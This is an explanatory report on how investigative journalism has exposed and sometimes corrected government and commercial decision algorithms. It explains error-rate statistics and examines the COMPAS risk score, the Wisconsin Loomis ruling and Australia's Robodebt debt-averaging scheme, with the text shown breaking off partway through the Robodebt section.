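# How well investigative reporting has corrected algorithms in use

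## What counts as an investigation and what counts as a correction

Governments and companies use software to make or guide decisions about individual people, such as who gets a loan, whose benefit claim gets a second look, and how many hours of home care a disabled person receives. Since the early 2010s, some journalists have specialized in investigating these systems, which is called algorithmic accountability reporting. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar of computational journalism, coined "algorithmic accountability" in magazine articles in 2013, as he notes in *The Algorithms Beat*. He developed the idea into a method in *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2014), written for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, and in his 2015 journal article *Algorithmic Accountability*. The best-known example of this reporting is a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, an American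 nonprofit newsroom, of a score that courts use to predict reoffending.

Some of the systems that reporters have examined since then are no longer in use, while others run much as before. Judging how well the reporting worked requires fairly strict definitions of "investigation" and "correction."

In this report, work counts as an investigation if it produces new evidence about a system already in use on real people. That rules out most writing about AI. The Reuters Institute looked at more than 700 British media reports in 2018, and around 60 percent focused on the industry's own products, initiatives or announcements, according to *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, an article from AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decisions.

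### Risk scores, fraud detectors and benefit algorithms

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an outcome is for a particular person. A credit score is a common example. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is a credit score?* describes it as a prediction of credit behavior, such as how likely someone is to repay a loan on time. A formula calculates the score from a person's credit report, and lenders use it to decide whether to offer a mortgage and at what interest rate.

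A fraud detector picks out benefit claims or claimants for investigation. Some detectors follow fixed rules, such as flagging a mismatch between two agencies' records. Others use machine learning, where software derives patterns from past cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a machine-learning detector on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. The model scores each request that new claimants make for an advance while they wait for their first payment. High-risk requests go to a member of staff, who decides whether to pay. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department also sends staff a control group of randomly chosen requests and doesn't tell them which referrals came from the model.

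A benefit algorithm can calculate what someone is entitled to without predicting anything. Universal Credit also has one, which adds up a claimant's earnings over a monthly assessment period and reduces the benefit accordingly. One mother's period ran from the 30th of each month to the 29th of the next, and her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. In late 2017 she was paid on November 30 and December 29, so the system counted two months' wages in one period and cut her benefit. It counted no wages in the next period, but this didn't make up the loss. Working parents can earn a certain amount each month before their benefit shrinks, and she couldn't use that allowance in a period with no wages. *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay*, by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), describes how she and three other mothers took the department to court. The Court of Appeal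 ruled in 2020 that the software followed the regulations, but that the department's refusal to solve the problem was irrational.

These algorithms differ in how their errors can be proved. A payslip and a calendar are enough to show that a benefit was miscalculated. An investigator can identify a fraud detector's mistake by checking a flagged claim and finding no fraud. A risk score is much harder to prove wrong, because a person given a 20 percent chance of defaulting may default even if the score is accurate. Reporters need hundreds or thousands of cases to show that a score is wrong, or that it is wrong more often for some people than for others.

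### Where the evidence comes from

Investigations often start with interviews with affected people, which are sometimes the only way to learn that a system exists or what it does to a household. In Spain, a nonprofit telephoned women whom the interior ministry's software had assessed for their risk of further domestic violence. This is one of 40 cases in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), a study of campaigns to get rid of harmful algorithms. But an interview can't establish how common an experience is. It may not even establish that software was responsible, because a claimant whose payment stops rarely knows whether a model or a caseworker selected her.

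Court files come from other people's litigation. New York City's crime lab wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to estimate whether a suspect's DNA was present in a mixed sample. The tool weighs evidence and isn't a risk score, but it is a good example of how court files can reveal an algorithm's workings. The lab used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 on, ProPublica reported. In 2016 a federal judge ordered access to the source code, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). A defense expert, Nathan Adams, then found a function that discarded data under certain circumstances. The lab hadn't disclosed the function in its testimony or publications, according to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*. The public couldn't see the code until 2017, when Judge Valerie Caproni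 unsealed it at ProPublica's request, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

Few sources show a system as closely as a court file, but one exists only where somebody has a case and lawyers able to pursue it. The lawyers who challenged cuts to home care in Idaho spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time, according to Johnson and colleagues.

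In a records request, a reporter uses a freedom-of-information law to demand documents or data, which can include outcome data on whom the system flagged and what happened to them. Chicago published a list of 399,000 people with a police score for their risk of involvement in a shooting, along with ages, arrests and other details. *How Journalists Can Systematically Critique Algorithms* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2020) describes how *New York Times* reporters ran a regression on the list and found that gang affiliation counted for relatively little in the score, contrary to what the police had said. Data like these can reveal a pattern of errors but not its cause.

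Reporters can also ask for the code. Le Monde obtained the source code of three models that France's family benefits agency used between 2010 and 2023 to score recipients for fraud, according to *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* by Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom. A reporter can learn the exact inputs and rules from code, but learning the consequences also takes realistic profiles of people to run through it. Lighthouse got both in Rotterdam, where the city ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients by fraud risk. The model took 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments and whether someone played sports. Access to the model let the reporters show that it discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood, as *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) explains.

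The access reporters got in Rotterdam was also a fluke. Lighthouse had sent more than 100 requests across a dozen countries, and of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. The city released the training data by accident, inside the source code of some charts, as The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) relates. Refusal is far more typical. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, collected 51 requests about automated fraud detection that people had sent to the DWP through one public website. The department answered seven in full and 24 in part. Its usual ground for refusing was that fraudsters could exploit the information, which is a reasonable worry. In four cases, though, it released documents after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner, so access depended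 on persistence and legal knowledge.

Leaks and confidential sources can reveal what a deployer knew and when. In Sweden, confidential sources helped Lighthouse Reports establish that an agency had continued despite objections from its own data protection officer. Diakopoulos describes an older case from 2012, when the office of America's intelligence chief reported no data-mining activity of its own. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later contained a conflicting account of data mining at the National Security Agency. But leaks are usually partial, and the leaker chooses what to include. An internal memo expressing doubts about a system is stronger evidence of those doubts than of the system's error rate.

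The last route is output testing, in which a reporter feeds a system inputs and studies its answers without needing anyone's cooperation. In 2013 the *Wall Street Journal* simulated shoppers in different places and found that Staples, an office-supply chain, varied its online prices. Distance to a rival's store explained about 90 percent of the pattern. But the method works only on systems that outsiders can query, and outsiders cannot submit test claimants to a welfare office. Systems also change while reporters are testing them. Diakopoulos notes that Google typically changes its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year.

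Reporters who infer a system's inputs from its outputs can mistake a correlated trait for an actual input. During the 2012 election, ProPublica gathered thousands of Obama campaign emails, surveyed the recipients, and reported in one instance that the campaign was targeting by age. It was actually targeting by donation history, which correlated with age.

### False positive rate, precision and base rate

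Reporters who have the numbers still have to choose which ones to print. Suppose 100 of a benefits office's 1,000 claimants have errors in their claims. A fraud detector flags 150 people, 60 of whom have errors.

| | Error in the claim | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all people who have an error (100 out of 1,000, or 10 percent). Precision is the share of flagged people who have an error (60 out of 150, or 40 percent). The false positive rate is the share of people without an error whom the system flags (90 out of 900, or 10 percent).

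The last two figures are both based on the same 90 blameless people. A critic can divide them by everyone flagged and truthfully say that the system is wrong about 60 percent of the people it flags. The office can divide them by all honest claimants and reply, just as truthfully, that it leaves 90 percent of honest claimants alone. It can add that the system finds errors four times as often as picking names at random, which would turn up 15 in 150 where the system turned up 60.

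Suppose the same system is used on another group of 1,000 claims, of which only 20 contain errors. It still catches 60 percent of those, or 12, and still flags 10 percent of the rest, or 98. Its precision drops from 40 percent to about 11 percent, only because errors are rarer in this group.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) justified flagging Housing Benefit claims for review across the country by citing a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases involved the wrong payment. After three years of use, the figure was one in three, according to data that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and published in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The pilot may have covered claimants with an unusually high base rate of wrong payments, but a model that had gone stale could also explain the drop. The published figures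 aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Both of those Housing Benefit figures measure precision. That's typical, because investigators check the people a system flags and nobody checks the rest, so a deployer tends to know about the flagged people and little about the others. Working out a false positive rate requires checking unflagged people too, and one way to do that is with a random control group, like the one in the Universal Credit advances model. The DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective as that control group at identifying risk, but the measure of correctness it publishes is also a form of precision, the share of high-risk requests that staff went on to reject.

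### From no change to redress

What happens to a system after an investigation falls on a rough scale. The lowest outcome is no change, where the deployer denies the problem or says nothing and carries on. The next is repair, where the deployer changes the system or the procedure around it and keeps using it. Universal Credit's payday problem ended in repair, when new regulations let the department move one of the two wage payments into a different period, at first by hand and from August 2021 automatically.

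Suspension stops a system but leaves open the possibility of its return. The US Federal Trade Commission's five-year ban on facial recognition at Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, counts as a suspension because the company may try again when the ban ends. Abandonment is a decision to stop for good, as when Twitter gave up the algorithm that cropped users' photographs. Johnson and colleagues define abandonment more broadly. They include systems that nobody ever switched on, and they count a product sold to dozens of police departments as abandoned if a single department dropped it. By that definition, 24 of their 40 systems had been abandoned, but this is weak evidence of how often reporting succeeds because they picked cases where a campaign already existed.

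Redress means reversing past decisions or compensating the people they harmed. It can't simply be ranked at the top of the scale, because a deployer can scrap a system and pay nobody, or pay people and keep the system. The first is more common. In most of the cases where an owner abandoned a system already in use, Johnson and colleagues found no review of past decisions. In Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut disabled people's home care, a settlement gave $460,000 to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others with similar cuts got nothing. The Universal Credit repair didn't cover past decisions, so claimants who had lost money before November 16, 2020 had to challenge each decision themselves.

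### Why a stop after an article may have another cause

The dates of an article and a system's shutdown can't show on their own that the article caused the shutdown, but they can sometimes rule it out. Rotterdam used its fraud scores from 2017 to 2021, and Lighthouse published in March 2023, so the article can't have ended their use. The reporters' questions might conceivably have played a part, since they had spent about two years on requests by the time they published, but nothing on record suggests it. The payday repair clearly resulted from a court judgment, as the department amended its regulations within five months of the ruling.

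More often, several pressures coincide. In July 2025 the DWP published detailed fairness figures for its advances model for the first time. It also announced that it would retrain the model because some age groups and non-UK nationals were more likely to be referred without being more likely to have their requests rejected. Computer Weekly, a trade publication, had covered an earlier internal analysis in *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, but the Public Law Project, a legal charity, got that document released. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had also raised concerns, as the National Audit Office notes in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, and the Information Commissioner had warned the department that it risked contempt of court over its secrecy. The department itself says it retrains the model as part of routine maintenance.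 Each of these may partly explain the changes.

The pressures also reinforce one another. For example, lawyers find a flaw, reporters publicize it, a politician reads the story and writes to the agency, and agency staff who already had doubts may find them easier to voice. Deployers could do much to clarify which pressures led to their decisions by giving their reasons, but Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few did. Working only from public sources, they suspected that shareholder pressure and financial projections had sometimes mattered too.

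A reader can check only the date the system went live, the date of the first report, who ordered the change, and the reason they gave. An order or resignation letter that cites the reporting is strong evidence that the reporting mattered. Stopping the system within days of publication, with no lawsuit or audit pending, is decent evidence. If a court had the case before any reporter did, it is safer to assume that the court would have reached the same result without the reporting, perhaps later.

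## The COMPAS risk score in American courts

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk score for people who have been arrested or convicted. Its developer, Northpointe, has sold it to sheriffs, courts and prison departments across the United States. The score became famous on May 23, 2016, when ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that its mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants. A state supreme court cited that finding within two months. Researchers have argued about it ever since, and COMPAS is still in use.

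### What the score measures and who uses it

Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. Their COMPAS score draws on 137 questions, none of them about race. The answers come from criminal records or from the defendant. Many questions are about past arrests, but others ask whether a parent ever went to prison, how many friends use drugs, or whether a hungry person has a right to steal.

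The software turns the answers into several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of any new crime and one for the risk of violent crime. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A separate part of the report lists the defendant's needs, such as treatment for addiction. The company treats the formula as a trade secret, so a defendant can check the answers but can't see how the software combines them.

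Jurisdictions use the scores differently. Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS in 2008 because its jails were overcrowded and the sheriff's office didn't want to build another. Judges there see the scores when they decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin's corrections department introduced COMPAS statewide in 2012 and attached the scores to the reports that judges read before sentencing. Sentencing is the more contentious use, and Brennan testified that he hadn't designed the software for it.

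Brennan gave that testimony in the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor and Zilly's lawyer agreed on a year in county jail. In February 2013 the judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, threw out the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. After hearing Brennan that November, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that originally without the score. Judges rarely say so plainly how a score affected a sentence. The reduction came from Zilly's appeal, two and a half years before the article.

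### ProPublica's test in Broward County

Northpointe had published a validation study of COMPAS in 2009, and researchers at Florida State University had examined Broward's use of the score in 2010. Both found that it predicted about equally well for Black and white people, but neither checked whether it tended to overestimate risk for one group and underestimate it for the other.

ProPublica's reporters chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they used a records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 from the sheriff's office. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and, to compare scores with outcomes, looked them up in court and jail records through April 1, 2016, matching on name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found wrong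 matches in just under 4 percent.

The main test covered 7,214 people, supposedly all with two years of follow-up. Reoffending meant a new crime that led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. The reporters counted a medium or high score as a flag because Northpointe's guide said supervising agencies took more interest in both than in low scores.

| ProPublica's figures | Black defendants | White defendants |
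|---|---|---|
| People in the test | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black people and 349 of 1,488 white people. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. When the reporters held age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending constant in a regression, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

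The article's table made the main figure easy to misread. It put 44.9 percent beside the words "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend," which sounds like the share of flagged Black defendants who did not reoffend. That share was 37 percent, and it was higher for white defendants, at 41 percent.

Northpointe based its defense on that second pair of numbers. It disputed the analysis in a letter before ProPublica published it, and later in 2016 it released a rebuttal that Brennan co-wrote. The company argued that a flag meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race, because similar shares of flagged Black and white defendants reoffended. ProPublica had printed the same precision figures, so the two sides mostly agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which ones showed whether the score was fair.

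### Why both sides could be right

Could a better score have satisfied both? Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University showed that it couldn't, short of a far more accurate prediction than anyone has. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from an identity that holds for any system that flags people:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

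Here p is the base rate, PPV is the precision and FNR is the share of true cases that the system misses. The identity follows from the definitions of these rates. If half of 1,000 defendants will reoffend and a score misses 35 percent of those 500, it correctly flags 325. If its precision is 60 percent, it makes two wrong flags for every three correct ones, so it also flags about 217 of the 500 people who won't reoffend, a false positive rate of 43 percent.

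Suppose the score has the same precision and misses the same share of reoffenders in a second group of 1,000 people, of whom 400 will reoffend. It correctly flags 260 people and wrongly flags about 173. Since 600 people in this group won't reoffend, the false positive rate is 29 percent. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

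The gap in Broward was wider than in this example because the shares of missed reoffenders differed too. White defendants' scores bunched at the low end, so a single cutoff caught a smaller share of white reoffenders. When the reporters raised the cutoff to 8, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

One could instead make the error rates equal across groups. Suppose the score wrongly flags 30 percent of non-reoffenders and misses 35 percent of reoffenders in both groups. If 50 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second reoffend, then about 68 percent of flagged defendants in the first group will reoffend, compared with 59 percent in the second. A judge who knew this would have reason to take a flag more seriously for defendants in the first group, an outcome that critics of racial bias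 would not want.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a parallel result for scores that give probabilities. It considered three conditions: a given score means the same probability of reoffending in each group, non-reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and so do reoffenders. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies however the score is produced, so it also covers human judges who estimate risk. The same conflict appears in the Swedish data on parents' benefits discussed later.

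The unequal false positive rates that ProPublica found don't show that Northpointe built race into its formula or that its programmers made a mistake. When base rates differ between groups, as they did in Broward, any score that is equally precise for both must have unequal false positive rates, unequal shares of missed reoffenders, or both. The inequality can still cause harm, because Chouldechova showed that if flagged people receive harsher penalties, the group with the higher false positive rate is treated more harshly on average, even among people who will not reoffend. Her analysis doesn't cover uses where a high score brings extra help. An agency that uses COMPAS to assign places in drug treatment can tolerate false positives that would be hard to defend in a bail hearing.

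The base rates count people as "reoffending" if they are arrested again. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing, and a score that is equally precise about arrests may not be equally precise about crimes. Arrest data can't show how much of the gap this explains, which seriously limits both Northpointe's defense and the investigation.

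### The error in ProPublica's data

Three years later Matias Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission writing in a private capacity, found a mistake in the reporters' two-year sample. The court records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could be followed for two full years. The reporters correctly dropped such people if they had not reoffended, but kept those who had. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, counted 998 reoffenders who should not have been in the sample.

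Removing the reoffenders included by mistake lowers the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It also lowers precision, from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the mistake did not affect that group. The shares of missed reoffenders barely change. The racial disparity in errors, the finding that made the article famous, therefore remains.

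The article claimed that 61 percent of the people flagged went on to commit another crime, which it called somewhat better than a coin flip. The corrected figure is 52 percent. But a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because flagging people at random would have been right 36 percent of the time. By the corrected numbers, the score picks out reoffenders about 1.4 times as well as chance, slightly better than the original data suggested.

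Northpointe had used the same dataset in its rebuttal and missed the error too, as had many academics who worked with the data. The mistake was found because ProPublica had posted its data and calculations online. Northpointe has never opened its own formula to similar scrutiny.

### The Wisconsin ruling

Eric Loomis's case brought COMPAS before the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. In 2013 the trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk score, and sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

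Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he couldn't test the accuracy of a secret formula, the score described groups rather than him, and it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments on July 13, 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote in the court's opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report, that using sex made the prediction more accurate, and that a judge who weighed the score alongside other factors was still sentencing an individual.

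The court did put limits on the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. And every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings:

- The vendor has kept the formula secret.
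- The score identifies groups of high-risk people, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- It compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe didn't develop it for sentencing.

ProPublica's article probably strengthened the court's warning about race, but the court's other warnings would very likely have come without it. Bradley cited the investigation and summarized its main result, while noting that Northpointe disputed it. However, the court had heard oral argument on April 5, seven weeks before the article appeared, and Wisconsin had already stopped putting scores in presentence reports until the court decided. The opinion also cited older research on race and on COMPAS's accuracy, including a 2007 review that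 advised California against using COMPAS on individual prisoners. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections already knew that the state had no local validation study, and in January 2016 it had circulated a memo, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), about fitting the scores to the state.

The warnings may also have little effect. Loomis's presentence report had already cautioned that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence," but the prosecutor still cited the scores as a factor in the sentence, and the judge read them out. A warning that studies have "raised questions" is weaker still, because it gives the judge no indication of how large the disparity is or what to do about it.

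Loomis got no new hearing. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the state supreme court accepted this. The court also did not order a review of anyone else's sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### New names for a product still in use

ProPublica and Equivant, the vendor of COMPAS, drew opposite lessons from the ruling, though both described it fairly. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) led with the court's concerns and the warning labels. Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* has the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing."

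Northpointe kept marketing COMPAS. Three weeks after the article, Northpointe (2016) announced a new COMPAS product for specialty courts, such as drug courts. The company renamed itself Equivant in 2017 but kept the name "Northpointe Suite" for its software. By 2019 it was preparing a successor to its separate pretrial scale. According to Stanford Law School (2019), Northpointe had developed the existing scale using data on 2,831 felony defendants from a single study in Kent County, Michigan.

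Equivant now sells a revised version, COMPAS-R, alongside the older COMPAS. Its product page, *Risk Needs Assessments*, describes COMPAS-R as having fewer questions and "point-additive, transparent" scoring, meaning that a reader can follow how the points add up to the score. This addresses the complaint about secrecy that both the reporters and Loomis made. Equivant doesn't mention either as the reason for the change, and a simpler questionnaire is also cheaper for agencies to run.

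Agencies also kept using COMPAS. Michigan's public defenders reported the ProPublica findings to their colleagues in June 2016, in SADO's *Study Finds Race-related Errors in COMPAS Recidivism Algorithms* (2016). The following February, the Michigan Department of Corrections (2017) published a manual of more than 100 pages on using COMPAS in presentence reports. San Diego County Probation's *Northpointe Suite Software and COMPAS SB135 Re-Entry Assessment Training* shows that the county was training probation staff on COMPAS in the 2023–24 fiscal year.

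The Wisconsin Department of Corrections reported for fiscal year 2025 that it assesses people with COMPAS from intake on, and that the results influence every later stage, including which programs people enter and how closely officers supervise them. By November 2025, the department's secretary was Jared Hoy, who had once compared the system to a "giant correctional pinball machine," with scores available at each decision point.

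On the scale set out earlier, Wisconsin's outcome was a repair of the procedure around the score. The sheriff's office in Broward, where the evidence came from, said it would review the findings.

### Why research changed more than the courts did

The article influenced researchers more than corrections departments, largely because it was easier for researchers to act on. They only had to download a file, while a corrections department had to replace a tool its staff used every day. Barenstein called the Broward data perhaps the most widely used dataset in the study of algorithmic fairness, and the dispute over it gave the field a concrete problem involving real people. COMPAS cost Broward about $22,000 a year, and the sheriff's office saw it as a way to let more people out of jail.

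The research also gave officials a defensible reason to wait. Once Northpointe showed that its score was about equally precise for Black and white defendants, judges faced experts on both sides, and the theorems meant that no change to the formula would satisfy them all. Bradley wrote that the court was in no position to judge the reliability of the research, and that citing a study did not endorse it. Given that position, the court's decision to require a warning label is roughly what one would expect.

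The article and the lawsuit also dealt with different issues. ProPublica had found a racial disparity in the errors of scores that judges in one Florida county saw before trial. Loomis was challenging his sentence in Wisconsin, and he objected to the score's secrecy, its reliance on group statistics and its use of sex. He made no claim under the equal protection clause, the part of the Constitution most directly concerned with unequal treatment. So the best-known evidence against COMPAS reached the court only as background, and the court never had to decide whether a false positive rate nearly twice as high for Black defendants was lawful.

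Zilly would have been an unusually strong plaintiff because his judge admitted to being swayed by the score. The disparity exists across thousands of people, and no single defendant can show that he is one of the 805. Even someone who later stayed out of trouble would need to prove that the score had changed the judge's mind. In Broward, the judge who handled most release hearings told ProPublica that he hadn't relied on COMPAS in a couple of years, and the reporters found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer detention, which poverty might also explain. A later study of the same data by the economist Bo Cowgill found that crossing from one risk label to the next affected defendants' treatment. That is decent evidence that the scores matter in general, but it can't show that any particular defendant spent longer in jail because of one.

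## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and ended in November 2019. The software used a method that couldn't establish whether a person owed anything, and the government had no legal basis for collecting debts that rested on that method alone. According to Justice Jonathan Beach in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion this way from about 433,000 people.

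Newspapers were printing accounts of false debts within about three months of the full launch. Simple arithmetic showed that the critics were right, whereas the argument over COMPAS was about which statistic mattered. The government still kept the scheme for almost three more years, until its own lawyers said it couldn't defend the method in court.

### How averaging created false debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report wages to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, compared the two sets of figures. If the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights.

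Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| On benefits | No | Yes |
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

She truthfully told Centrelink that she earned nothing while on benefits, so she owes nothing, but the software now credits her with A$13,000 of income over that time. The resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. If, for illustration, a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar, the software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. The scheme could add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435.

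The average gives the correct total for the year but the wrong income for every fortnight. The errors don't cancel out, because she received no benefits in the months when the software understated her income. Averaging works only for people who earned a steady amount throughout the period, and the department had evidence that few of its debtors did. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

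Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit helped end the scheme, had a debt much like the one in the example. The Conversation reported that she had worked full-time for half the financial year and then become a student.

For years before Robodebt, Centrelink compared its records with the tax office's and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details when the recipient couldn't settle the matter. Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week and left it to recipients to disprove the debt. These details come from the overview by the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme held in 2022 and 2023, as reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

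Disproving a debt was hard. Some debts went back five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Many people had moved and never saw a letter, and in the 2015 pilots about 60 percent of recipients didn't respond. Others logged on and confirmed their annual income, which was correct, without being warned that the software would average it. By January 27, 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged income, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

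### Legal advice before the launch

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that they should develop the plan.

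The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later left out averaging and said the government would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet approved it as part of a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the legal problem had disappeared.

### How the government answered the press

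In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of reports of wrong debts. Some people had first heard about theirs from a debt collector, and one report concerned a young man's suicide. In December, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organizations, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, explaining that averaging produced inaccurate debts. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, made the same objection in a 2017 article, but at the time he thought Centrelink couldn't possibly have calculated debts that way.

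The government made some repairs. From February to August 2017 the department stopped averaging for people who had received a first letter but hadn't finished their review. It also added a manual step before the software could calculate an averaged debt. The Royal Commission accepted that Tudge partly wanted a better system, but found he also wanted to save face and wouldn't consider giving up averaging.

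Even the public argument about errors missed most of the problem. The department said that about 80 percent of its first letters had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent the error rate. But people in that 20 percent received no debt. The worse errors were among the 80 percent, because most people who went through the system ended up with a debt based on averaging.

Tudge's media adviser, Rachelle Miller, told the Royal Commission that he gave firm instructions to "shut down" the coverage, Crikey reported. She placed stories about welfare cheats with friendlier outlets, including *The Australian*. When that newspaper ran one on January 26, 2017, Tudge went on the radio the same day and called the story significant, without saying that his office had supplied the information. The office looked for people who really did owe money, preferably a lot, and didn't publicize the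 debts that had turned out to be wrong. Fraud accounted for 0.1 percent of the debt raised in the 2015–16 financial year, according to a government briefing that the Commission inferred Tudge had seen.

The office and the department then released personal details of a benefit recipient who had criticized Centrelink in an opinion piece. That person's debt was unrelated to Robodebt. Miller said the legal advice allowed them to give journalists specific information that contradicted the original article, according to The New Daily (2023). She also said that fewer people spoke to the media afterward, "which was the intention." An ACOSS witness agreed that the release had a chilling effect. The Royal Commission inferred that the release was largely responsible for the drop in stories, though it acknowledged that there may have been other reasons. It called Tudge's use of recipients' information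 an abuse of power, in a passage reproduced on the blog North Coast Voices.

In 2019 a later minister, Stuart Robert, defended the scheme by claiming that 99.2 percent of the debts were correct. The Commission could get an error rate as low as 0.8 percent only if it counted no errors except debts that an outside tribunal had changed. The department's own reviews had changed about 16 percent of debts. The calculation also treated every unchallenged debt as accurate, which is an especially weak assumption when people often couldn't tell how the department had arrived at the amount of their debt.

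### Why the official inquiries didn't stop it

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017 that covered whether the scheme was legal. Officials from the social services department met the Ombudsman's staff on January 16 and didn't mention the 2014 legal advice. They then obtained new advice from one of the same lawyers, who said averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that when the Ombudsman asked for the department's advice in February, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, decided to send only the new document.

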